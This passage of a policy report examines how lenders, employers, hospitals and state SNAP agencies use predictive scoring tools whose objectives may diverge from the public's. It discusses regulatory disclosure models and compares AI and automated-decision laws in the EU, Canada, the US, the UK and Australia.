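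For example, suppose a lender gains $100 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $500 on a default. Lending is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 500/600, or 83%. Suppose the loan also saves the customer $100 if they repay it, because the alternative is a more expensive loan, and costs them $100 in charges if they default. Counting both sides, the loan is worth making when the chance of repayment is above 600/800, or 75%. The lender turns away everyone between 75% and 83%, even if its tool estimates each customer's chance of repayment perfectly. A regulator sees only the refusals, so it may not know whether the lender refused a customer because of the risk or because of the district she lives in.

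In hiring, a manager may care only about finding productive staff, while the company also wants to avoid discrimination and the public wants fair access to jobs. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, describe how Amazon tested a CV-screening tool it had developed and found that it systematically disadvantaged women. Amazon scrapped the tool, but another company could keep such a result secret. Cofone and Strandburg regard both public and private decision-makers as agents of the public, to varying degrees. This is easier to accept for a welfare office than for a private employer, though anti-discrimination laws already give the public some say in how employers hire.

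### Food-stamp errors

Public agencies face financial pressure too, even though they have no shareholders. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) helps about 36 million Americans buy food. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, and the states run the programme. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* explains that a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, will make most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits. Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026) reports that the charges begin in 2027 and that only nine states had rates below 6% in 2025. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that the states would together owe roughly $9 billion at 2025 error rates.

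Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the states that have bought AI tools to find errors. Marketplace describes such systems as untested. Michigan's tool checks payments before the state issues them. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), a senior official told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and caught more than $150,000 of potential errors in about 1,500 case reads. These potential errors may not have been confirmed, so the figures do not show how often the tool flagged a correct payment. The ACLU, a civil rights organisation, has asked the state for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language.

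Whether such a tool serves the public depends on which errors the penalty counts. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* explains that a payment error occurs when a household gets too much or too little, whether or not anyone meant to break the rules. The national payment error rate, 10.6% in 2025, therefore does not measure fraud. Overpayments were about seven times as common as underpayments, so a developer who trains a tool on past errors will mostly teach it to find overpayments.

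An error rate calculated only from payments would leave out families that the state wrongly turns away, because they receive none. Suppose a state pays 10,000 households $200 each a month, or $2 million in total, and $210,000 of this is overpaid, for an error rate of 10.5%. Of these households, 2,000 have irregular earnings and account for $120,000 of the overpayments. If the state works out their earnings more carefully and removes $100,000 of overpayments, its rate falls to 5.8%. If it instead demands so many documents that all 2,000 households give up, its rate falls to 5.6%. Either way, the state avoids a charge of about $300,000 a month, but in the second case the households lose $280,000 a month that they were entitled to.

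This can happen without any official intending it, because someone who watches only the error rate will think the two policies are about equally good. Little evidence exists yet on what states are doing. Vollers reports in *Red states target SNAP fraud, errors under threat of costly federal penalties* that Republican proposals mostly involve checking households more often, and do less about the administrative failings behind most of the waste. More checks could also add to an agency's work without reducing its errors.

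The penalty has a reasonable defence. *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (Rachidi, 2026) argues that the debate has overlooked low-income households, whom improper payments affect most. Families have to repay overpayments, usually out of later benefits, so a tool that prevents an overpayment saves them from a debt. Reason also cites a survey in which states reported spending more on training, quality checks and technology to improve accuracy. The penalty does seem to be making states care about payment errors. If the federal government wants them to care equally about wrongful refusals, it will have to count wrongful refusals too.

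### A regulator who can see everything

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) ask what a regulator should do about deployers whose aims differ from society's. They begin with a case without this conflict, in which a public-spirited planner both builds the tool and makes the decisions. As in the hospital example with weights, the programme has limited room, and the planner maximises a total of benefits that may give some groups more weight.

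The planner does best to predict the intended outcome for each kind of person as accurately as possible, then admit people whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, which is lower for groups with a higher weight. If the threshold is eight hospital days saved for patients with a weight of 1, it is about 5.3 days for patients with a weight of 1.5. The weight changes the threshold but not the predictions, so a planner who cares a great deal about equality trains the tool the same way as one who doesn't. Neither would hide group membership from the training software or require its predictions to satisfy a fairness measure, because either step would lose information.

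Rambachan and colleagues show that this holds even when the recorded outcome is a biased proxy. The planner trains the tool to predict the proxy, then corrects the predictions using her beliefs about how the proxy relates to the intended outcome. This is consistent with the finding that extra features can make a tool worse, as the example of the two men with two arrests each shows. A planner who knows how often an offence leads to an arrest in each neighbourhood can divide each man's expected arrests by that rate, which puts the men in the right order. Adding the neighbourhood makes the tool worse only when the deployer skips this correction. In practice few deployers know these rates, so dropping the feature may still be the safer choice.

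The problem is harder in a market where private firms make the decisions and some of them discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues assume that people with the same relevant characteristics do equally well on average, whatever their group, and that the regulator wants to stop discrimination but does not otherwise aim for equality. The regulator can only decide which characteristics firms may use.

Suppose 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, have passed a skills test for 50 jobs, and nothing else predicts how well they will work. Forty of the A applicants and 10 of the B applicants live north of the river. A firm that doesn't discriminate picks at random and hires about 25 from each group. A firm that prefers group A but may not use group membership can hire everyone from the north instead, and gets 40 from A and 10 from B. The regulator could ban the use of addresses, but a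 delivery company may have a good reason to want drivers who know the northern streets. Rambachan and colleagues call this the *flexibility trade-off*: each characteristic that the regulator allows helps some firms to predict better and helps others to discriminate. The regulator has to set one rule for the whole market, and in the model some discrimination always remains.

Prediction tools change this if the regulator can see the data, the training procedure and the decision rule. The regulator can then check whether addresses predict good work at each firm, allow the delivery company to use them, and forbid their use at the firm where they predict nothing. The discriminating firm has to choose as an honest one would, and the level of discrimination in the model falls to zero. If firms disclose only their decision rules, the regulator gains nothing from their use of algorithms, because it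 can see that a firm favours northerners but still cannot tell whether the firm has a reason to.

"Zero" here means only that discriminating firms make the same choices as honest firms with the same information. If one group has had fewer chances to acquire the relevant skills, honest firms will still hire fewer of its members. Rambachan and colleagues also assume that an audit reveals the true relationships between characteristics and outcomes, although a real regulator would have a limited sample and might not get every file.

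### When nobody agrees on the outcome

The model's most important assumption for decision-support tools is that the regulator and the firms agree on which outcome is worth predicting. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and ask whether there is any common definition of a good employee.

Suppose the discriminating firm defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. People in the north live nearer the warehouse and are late less often. The firm hands over all its data, and the regulator finds that addresses do predict recorded lateness. Under the model's rule, the regulator must allow the firm to use them. The firm again hires 40 people from A and 10 from B, this time by choosing a convenient target variable instead of using a misleading feature.

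Disclosure still helps, because it tells the regulator that the firm predicts punctuality. But in the model the regulator can only allow or forbid characteristics. It cannot judge the target or order a different one. Rambachan and colleagues give the hospital tool that predicted cost as an example of disagreement over the target, and they leave such disagreements to future research. Their result therefore helps regulators who suspect a deployer of abusing an agreed goal, but it gives little help to regulators who object to the goal itself.

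### A regulator who sees only a summary

A regulator may also be unable to get complete disclosure, or to understand it. A modern credit model can combine hundreds of variables in thousands of small rules, and the lender may regard it as a trade secret. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who sees only a simple description of such a model.

In their main version, the lender wants the most accurate predictions it can get, while the regulator also wants a small difference in average scores between groups. The description is a linear regression that summarises the lender's scores using a few variables. The regulator says what the coefficients on those variables should be, and the lender may use any model whose summary matches. If $x_S$ stands for the variables in the summary, the lender's best reply is

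$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta^{R} + r^{L}(x).$$

The regulator sets the first part by choosing the coefficients $\beta^R$. The lender chooses the remainder, $r^L(x)$, exactly as it would have without regulation. The regulator therefore controls only what the summary includes, so the choice of variables matters a great deal.

Many tools for explaining models pick the variables that account for most of the variation in the scores, which can miss a conflict between the deployer and the public. Suppose a hiring manager's tool adds 10 points for a degree and takes off 10 for a gap in the CV. Half of the men and half of the women who apply have degrees. Only a tenth of applicants have gaps, but that is 18% of the women and 2% of the men. Degrees account for more of the variation in scores, so a one-variable summary will report the effect of a degree, which is the same for both sexes. It will leave out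 the effect of gaps, which lower women's average score by 1.6 points compared with men's. A company worried about sex discrimination should check the effect of gaps instead. If it limits the deduction to two points, the difference falls to 0.32.

Blattner and colleagues prove that the best summary uses the variables that best explain the difference between the model the lender wants and the model the regulator wants. If the regulator is worried about a gap between groups, these are the variables that best predict a person's group, and they may predict repayment poorly.

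### The credit study

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. The complex model used 518 variables to predict whether the borrower would avoid default for two years. The simple models were linear formulas with five variables, and the summaries also used five. The researchers counted an applicant as approved if the predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The table compares applicants from ethnic minorities with everyone else. Prediction error is the average squared difference between the score and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

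| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no regulation | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's simple model | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

Without regulation, the complex model approved minority applicants about 4.5 percentage points less often. A general summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted one almost eliminated it. The general summary focused on past missed payments. The targeted one also included average credit limits and whether people paid off their cards, which better indicate who has had easy access to credit. Forcing the lender to use its own simple model left a gap of 1.8 points and made the predictions worse. Both the lender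 and the regulator would prefer the complex model with a targeted summary.

The column of score gaps is less encouraging. With the targeted summary, minority applicants still scored four points lower on average, a slightly larger gap than under the regulator's simple model. This would matter if the lender used scores to set interest rates as well as to approve loans. A regulator should therefore choose its summary based on how the lender will use the scores.

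The study also shows when targeting makes little difference. In a second test, the regulator was worried about losses in a recession, in which the researchers assumed that a group of 50,000 riskier people would all default. The lender's prediction error in the recession fell from 0.178 to 0.156 whether the summary was general or targeted. Past credit trouble was important both to the lender's predictions and to its conflict with the regulator, so a general summary covered most of what the regulator needed.

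These simulations used real data, but they made the regulator's job easier than it would be in practice. The simulated regulator had the lender's data and could work out the coefficients it wanted. The simulated lender was indifferent to the gap but did not want to widen it. A lender that wanted to exclude a group could use the remainder, $r^L(x)$, to do so, and a regulator might not detect this from a five-variable summary. The researchers also had to use names and addresses to infer who belonged to a minority.

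The comparison also somewhat understates how accurate simple models can be. A linear formula that used all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, only a little above the complex model's 0.0934. Most of the loss in accuracy came from cutting the number of variables to five. Nobody could remember 518 coefficients, but a lender could print them, and a regulator could look up any that worried it.

### When a simple model is the better choice

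Blattner and colleagues give an exact condition for choosing between the two approaches. Let $f^L$ be the lender's preferred model and $f^R$ the regulator's. The complex model with a summary is better for the regulator if

$$\min_\beta E\big[(f^L - f^R - x_S'\beta)^2\big] < \min_\beta E\big[(f^R - x_S'\beta)^2\big].$$

A simple, transparent model is the better choice when the regulator loses less by forcing its preferred model into a simple formula than it loses from the part of the disagreement that the summary fails to capture. This happens when the regulator's ideal is easier to describe than the disagreement. The summary and the simple model may use different variables.

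If a law bases a benefit on income and household size, the right side is zero, because a formula with those two variables is ideal and the agency has no good reason to use anything more complicated. Simple models also work well when the conflict is large and spread over many variables. Suppose a lender makes much of its money from late fees and uses hundreds of details about people's spending to find customers who will pay late but eventually pay. A five-variable summary would not capture that, so the regulator might well prefer a cruder model that it can read in full.

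A complex model needs no summary when the developer and deployer disagree only about which patients matter. A developer may care about patients everywhere, for example, while a hospital cares only about its own. If both want the most accurate prediction for each patient and there is plenty of data, a flexible model can suit both. A simple model has to give up accuracy for some patients to gain it for others, and the developer would make that trade-off for patients everywhere rather than for the hospital's. But if there is little data on patients like the hospital's, even a flexible model may predict badly for them.

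### Using errors as grounds for asking more

Before a regulator can design a targeted summary, it has to suspect a particular conflict. Cofone and Strandburg propose looking for one in the tool's *error profile*, which is how its mistakes divide between wrongly flagged and wrongly missed cases, and between groups. If the mistakes are mostly of one kind or fall mostly on one group, the law should presume that the deployer must disclose more. The deployer can rebut the presumption by explaining the pattern. If it can't, the regulator can ask for further details in stages.

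The lender at the start of this section shows why a tool's mistakes are evidence of its deployer's goals. If the lender refuses 100 people who each have a 78% chance of repaying, it turns away about 78 good customers to avoid about 22 defaults. That ratio indicates how it weighs its own losses against its customers' access to credit. Similarly, if a state's food-stamp tool found 80% of overpayments but only 20% of underpayments, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the state had set it up to save money. The state might answer that the tool had far more overpayments to learn from. That could be true, but the state would have to show it, perhaps by training the tool on more underpayments and reporting the result.

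Different base rates can also produce an uneven profile, as in the reoffending example, so the profile alone doesn't prove bad intentions. Cofone and Strandburg avoid much of this difficulty by treating an uneven profile as a reason to investigate. They don't treat it as evidence of illegal discrimination or ask developers to build a fairness measure into the tool.

The more serious weakness is that an error profile can look good when the target variable is wrong. The hospital tool predicted cost almost equally accurately for Black and white patients, so checking its errors in predicting cost would not have revealed the problem. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest checking the share of places going to each group, but that would not have revealed it either. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who automatically qualified, so the tool might even have seemed to favour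 them. Researchers found the problem only when they compared the patients' illnesses. A regulator should therefore ask for errors measured against a second outcome, closer to the intended goal, as well as the one the developer chose.

Some errors are also missing from the records, as with refused loans. A state may never learn that a family it turned away was eligible. Unless somebody checks a sample of refused cases, the deployer can report only wrongful approvals, which are half of the error profile.

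### Would people game the tool?

Deployers often say they must keep a tool secret because people would otherwise game it. New York City officials, for instance, don't tell parents exactly how the school admissions lottery works, partly for this reason. The fear has some basis. Cofone and Strandburg cite a study of Uber drivers who used online groups to coordinate against the company's algorithm, though Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system.

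Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions all hold. The tool must rely on proxies loose enough to manipulate. The disclosed information must concern something people can change, and changing it must be worth the effort or expense. Finally, the change must improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

If a benefits agency announces that it reviews only claims with reported earnings above £400 a month, someone who earns £450 can report £390 and avoid a review. All four conditions hold here, so the agency should keep the threshold secret. But if a lender says that paying off a credit card every month raises a customer's score, customers who do so may actually become safer borrowers. And people can't change their age after learning that a tool uses it.

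The information that matters most for finding a wrong goal is mostly safe to publish by this test. People cannot change which outcome a developer chose to predict, or which records the developer trained the tool on. A patient who knows that a tool predicts spending might still book extra appointments, but few would go to that trouble for a weekly phone call. Totals are even safer to publish. The DWP could publish how often its reviews find errors among older or disabled claimants without teaching anybody how to cheat.

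A tool is also hardest to game when it measures what it should. It is much easier to look like a good worker by putting the right words in a CV than by faking a week's work. A deployer who expects widespread gaming is therefore partly admitting that its proxies are weak, which gives the public another reason to examine them.

### Trade secrets

The argument for trade secrecy is that a company will not spend money developing a tool if competitors can copy it. The strength of this argument depends on who paid for the development. When an agency builds its own tool, the public has already covered the cost, so secrecy has no investment to protect. When an agency orders a tool made to its specifications, the developer can include the development cost in its price. Cofone and Strandburg accept that the argument is stronger for a product sold to many customers. A firm that sells the same error-finding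 software to several states could lose business if one of them published the code.

Even then, they see little case for unlimited secrecy. A competitor can normally buy a product and take it apart, or invent the same thing independently, so a trade secret tends to last longer when the invention was harder to make. But a scoring tool stays inside one organisation, and outsiders see only scattered individual decisions. The deployer may also be the only one with the data, which it perhaps collected at little cost in the course of other business. A tool that cost little to develop can then stay secret for a very long time.

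Secrecy can also steer vendors' investment away from better tools. An agency may be unable to tell how good a tool is even after using it, much as a patient may not know whether an operation was necessary. If vendors know that nobody can check whether a tool finds the right people, they have more reason to spend money on sales than on improving the tool. Contracts that require disclosure may cost more or attract fewer bidders, and Cofone and Strandburg's argument doesn't establish how large these effects are. An agency can limit them by requiring vendors to disclose the target variable and error rates from the start, but the code only after a few years.

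A developer can state the objective and describe the training data of even the most complicated model, so it is also no excuse when some deployers say their models are too complicated for anyone to understand.

### Who should be told what

A deployer can defend secrecy more easily when the only alternative is to publish everything. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish between the people a tool scores, the wider public and commercial competitors, who would each use the information differently. A deployer can also give sensitive details to an auditor without publishing them. A state could apply this approach to its food-stamp tool roughly as follows.

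| Information | Who gets it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool predicts and which records it learned from | Everyone | Very small |
| Error rates by type and by group | Everyone | Very small |
| Why the tool flagged a household | That household | Some gaming, if the facts are easy to misreport |
| Exact thresholds and weights | Auditor | Gaming, if they leak |
| Code and full training data | Auditor; code perhaps published later | Copying by competitors, loss of privacy |

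A household needs to know why it was flagged so that it can correct a mistake, such as an old address or a job that has ended, but it doesn't need to see the code. A newspaper or campaign group needs the error rates, but not details about individual families.

The arrangement still depends on whom the auditor works for. Federal auditors are an obvious choice for food stamps, but they may look harder for missed overpayments than for families who gave up, because the federal government pays for most of the benefits and set the penalty that the states are trying to avoid. This is a good reason to publish the error rates instead of leaving them to an auditor. Michigan could report how many of the payments its tool flagged turned out to be correct, and how many households dropped out after a flag, without helping a competitor or a cheat.

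## What laws require deployers to state and prove

A state is unlikely to publish error rates it dislikes unless a law requires it to. Four questions help compare the laws that might: whether anyone must state the goal, whether anyone must justify the target variable as a measure of that goal, whether anyone must check what happens to people once the tool is in use, and who can compel a change.

### Purpose in the EU AI Act

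The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed requirements. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many tools for hiring, education, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, who is usually the developer, but some fall on the deployer.

The provider has to state the tool's *intended purpose*. CEE Legal Matters quotes the Act's definition, "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", and traces the idea to product-safety law. Because of that origin, a provider can state a tool's use without stating the goal it serves. For a ladder, stating that it is for climbing is enough. But a hospital tool's intended purpose could be "selecting patients for a care programme", which leaves open whether the programme exists to improve health or to save money.

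Deloitte distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its internal objective. In its example, a language model's objective is to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a personnel department with employees' questions. A tool can therefore have a respectable intended purpose but an objective that serves it badly.

The definition does help regulators, because it covers what the provider writes in sales materials as well as in the manual and technical documents. If a company advertises a tool for finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care, it can't easily defend the tool by citing a manual that describes it as a predictor of cost.

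General-purpose chatbots fit the definition poorly because they have no single use. A hospital that uses one to choose patients can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the documentation duties that involves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying documents, known failure modes and technical access. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then have to document a model while knowing almost nothing about its training.

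### What the data measure and what the tool optimises

The Act's data governance duty is its closest equivalent to a rule on construct validity. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who trains a tool on medical bills would have to write down something like "a patient's spending represents how much care the patient needs", which most doctors would question.

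Providers must also consider why personal data was originally collected, such as to obtain payment in the case of medical bills. They must check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a tool's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a child-welfare tool learns from cases its own advice has changed.

However, the article requires providers to formulate the assumption and does not expressly require them to test it. Its data standards also depend on the intended purpose, so if the provider describes that purpose as predicting cost, accurate bills count as excellent data.

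The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain, including "what the system is designed to optimise for". The provider must give the rationale and assumptions behind its main design choices, explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, and report accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends the tool to be used. The provider must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The Omnibus did not change this list, though it lets smaller companies give the information on a simplified form.

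How much a regulator learns will depend on how providers fill in these entries. The answers below are invented.

| Entry | Thin answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Supports care management | Finds patients whom a weekly call would keep out of hospital |
| Optimises for | Predictive accuracy | Accuracy in predicting total spending over the next 12 months |
| Assumption about the data | Claims records are complete | The same spending means the same need in every group |
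| Why the metric is appropriate | It is standard in the industry | Doctors examined 300 patients, and spending tracked need well except among those with no regular doctor |

A regulator could send back the thin answers as incomplete. It would have more trouble rejecting documentation from a provider who gave the first three useful answers and then wrote "standard in the industry", because the annex sets no minimum for how closely the optimised quantity must follow the goal. The public would not see the exchange, since providers prepare this documentation for the authorities.

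Checking for group differences often requires data on ethnicity or health, which European privacy law restricts. The European Union used the Omnibus to widen an exception, so that deployers of high-risk tools, as well as providers, may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that no other data would do, control access to the data and delete it afterwards. The exception matters because the American researchers who compared patients with the same score could not have done so if the hospital had not recorded race. But the exception explicitly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias.

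### Oversight and the fundamental-rights assessment

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A ban on overriding the tool, like the one in Australia's aged-care assessments, would be hard to reconcile with these articles.

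The Omnibus weakened the Act's separate duty on "AI literacy". Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of understanding. Now they need only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. A hospital could probably comply with a general course on AI that doesn't cover what the hospital's own risk score predicts.

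Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before first using a high-risk tool. Freshfields lists these deployers as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Ordinary private employers are not on the list, so a company using a CV-screening tool like Amazon's could skip the assessment even though the tool is high-risk.

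The assessment begins with the processes in which the deployer will use the system "in line with its intended purpose" (activeMind.legal, *Article 27*). The deployer then describes who is affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the tool and how people can complain. A deployer who thinks hard about harm could discover a bad target variable, but the assessment starts from the provider's purpose and does not require the deployer to check whether the target variable serves it. The Omnibus allows deployers to paste in parts of their data-protection assessment and calls for the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire. Whether the template includes a question about the target variable may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 27.

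### When the Act applies and who enforces it

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Older tools get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a bank's tool has no such deadline. This gives banks a reason not to fix old tools. Replacing a bad target variable would probably count as a significant change, so a bank that did this in 2028 would take on the full set of duties,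 while a rival that left an equally bad tool unchanged would not.

The Act may also fail to cover some of the simplest tools. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers a machine-based system that "infers" how to produce its outputs, so it would probably exclude a formula that officials wrote themselves, such as Robodebt's averaging rule.

National *market surveillance authorities*, the bodies that police product safety, will do most of the enforcement. They can demand documents and training data, order corrections and take a system off the market. Article 82 also lets them act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This is the Act's strongest power against a badly chosen objective, because a provider can't defend the system by showing that its paperwork is complete. Equality bodies can also obtain the documents,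 but under the Omnibus they request them through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that refuse. National authorities remain responsible for a hospital that only uses such a system.

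### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and binds federal departments. It requires them to publish information on how effective their systems are "in meeting program objectives", a provision quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023). This goes further than anything in the EU's documentation rules. A department running a programme like Melbourne's would have to report on avoided admissions, and reporting high accuracy in predicting admissions would not be enough.

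The quoted 2023 version also requires departments to test data for bias, confirm that the data are relevant, and monitor outcomes on a schedule for compliance with the programme's legislation. New systems had to comply fully by October 2023 and existing ones by April 2024.

The Directive's weak point is that departments report on themselves. It does not prescribe how to measure effectiveness, so an agency running a disability benefit could report that its tool cut processing time by a third. That is useful, but it is not the benefit's objective. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, oversees the rules, and an independent regulator would probably be less willing to accept such a report.

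In the United States, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules cover *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such AI must write an impact assessment that states the tool's intended purpose and expected benefit, supports them with metrics or other analysis, and considers whether the data suit that purpose. The agency must also test the tool before use, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who oversee it, and offer people a way to appeal.

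Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and the memorandum gives the public no right to sue. It also does not bind the states, so it does not cover Michigan's food-stamp tool.

Under regulations from California's privacy agency, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those on loans, housing and jobs, must tell people the technology's specific purpose from 1 January 2027. A phrase like "to improve our services" is not specific enough. People can also ask how the technology reached a result about them and, in many cases, opt out. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority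 to change the decision. This gives businesses a reason to provide real human review, but also to claim they provide it when they don't.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans the use of AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Act, an unequal effect does not by itself prove intent. Nobody has suggested that the developers of the health-cost tool meant to disadvantage Black patients, so the ban would probably not have applied to it. But after a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand a description of a tool's purpose, its training data and the metrics its owner uses to judge it, which would be enough to find out that a tool predicts cost.

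### Registers in Britain and plans in Australia

Britain has no general AI statute, but government policy requires central departments to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool under a transparency standard. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, reviewed progress in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that departments had by then published 125 records, up from 33 a year earlier. Only 11 mentioned fraud, and only two of those, both from the data-protection regulator, dated from 2026. The technology department admitted that cases were missing.

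Eleven is a small number for a government that hopes data analytics will save up to £6 billion a year in fraud and error. The number may be small partly because departments reasonably fear helping criminals, and the committee itself warned against creating a reference library for them. But a department can name the outcome a tool predicts without revealing the tool's thresholds. Because the register's entries depend on departments' own diligence, the public learns least from it about the tools that departments would rather not discuss.

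Australia's plans come from the Robodebt Royal Commission, which recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under that framework, departments would explain in plain language how a process works, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The commission also wanted a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

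The government has not yet turned these plans into a general law. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and which kinds of personal information the programs use. Organisations will not have to state what the programs are meant to achieve.

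The table compares the main rules, together with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data.

| Rules | Applies from | State the goal? | Justify the target variable? | Check real results? | Who can compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 Dec 2027; products 2 Aug 2028; older public-authority tools by 2 Aug 2030 | Intended use | Must document it and give reasons; no minimum standard | Performance after sale | National authorities; AI Office for some systems |
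| EU GDPR | May 2018 | Yes, as the purpose of processing | Only indirectly, through necessity | No general duty | Data-protection authorities, courts |
| Canada's Directive | April 2019; 2023 version fully by April 2024 | Yes, in effect | Data must be relevant | Yes, against programme objectives | Treasury Board |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Main duties by 3 April 2026 | Yes, with expected benefit | Data must suit the purpose | Yes, by monitoring | The agency itself; White House budget office |
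| California's privacy rules | 1 Jan 2027 for automated decisions | Yes, specifically | No | Periodic risk reviews | Privacy agency, attorney general |
| Texas's AI Act | 1 Jan 2026 | If the attorney general asks | No | Metrics on request | Attorney general |
| UK transparency standard | Policy, being extended since 2024 | Yes | No | Departments describe performance | No outside regulator |
| Australia's planned framework | Not yet law | Likely, through plain-language explanations | Experts could examine the rules | Proposed audits | Proposed monitoring body |

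### What discrimination law adds

Older laws can sometimes regulate a target variable more directly than the new ones, though they weren't written for that purpose. In American employment law, a practice that looks neutral may still be illegal if it has a *disparate impact*, meaning that it falls more heavily on, for example, one race or sex. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but an applicant can still win by identifying a less disparate alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

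In the earlier example, a warehouse hires for punctuality and so takes most of its staff from group A. If the groups differ by race, the warehouse would have to show that punctuality matters for the job. An applicant might reply that the warehouse could instead select on how quickly and accurately people pack boxes in a trial shift. If a court agreed, it would in effect reject punctuality as the target variable. Under a similar test in EU law, the employer must have a legitimate aim and use appropriate and necessary means to achieve it.

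Disparate-impact cases are hard to bring. Applicants seldom know what a tool predicts, and they need data on group outcomes that only the employer holds. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

Zuiderveen Borgesius also notes that most discrimination statutes protect people only on listed grounds, such as skin colour, but a tool may sort people into new classes that match none of them. Ruth, whose bills are low because she works shifts far from the clinic, may have lost her place for reasons that no statute lists. He recommends considering rules for particular sectors, because different values are at stake in insurance and policing, for example.

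### Credit scores at the European Court of Justice

The GDPR requires an organisation to specify its purpose when it collects personal data. For risky uses, the organisation must also assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. A hospital might struggle to explain why it needs to rank patients by spending to find the sickest. Most of the well-known rulings, however, concern who made a decision and how to explain it.

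In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU law permits such decisions only in certain circumstances, usually with a right to have a person reconsider the case. So a developer can't always avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to someone else, and having a person nominally review the score may not be enough.

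In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be adequate, but supplying a complex formula is not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

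Explaining one result can also reveal a tool's objective. Ruth lost the last place in the care programme to Martin, who was less ill but had higher bills. An honest explanation would be that she would have got the place if she had spent a little over $2,500 more on medical care last year. She could see without statistics that this is a strange way to choose patients, but her complaint alone would not oblige the hospital to change the formula for everyone.

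### Courts and public agencies

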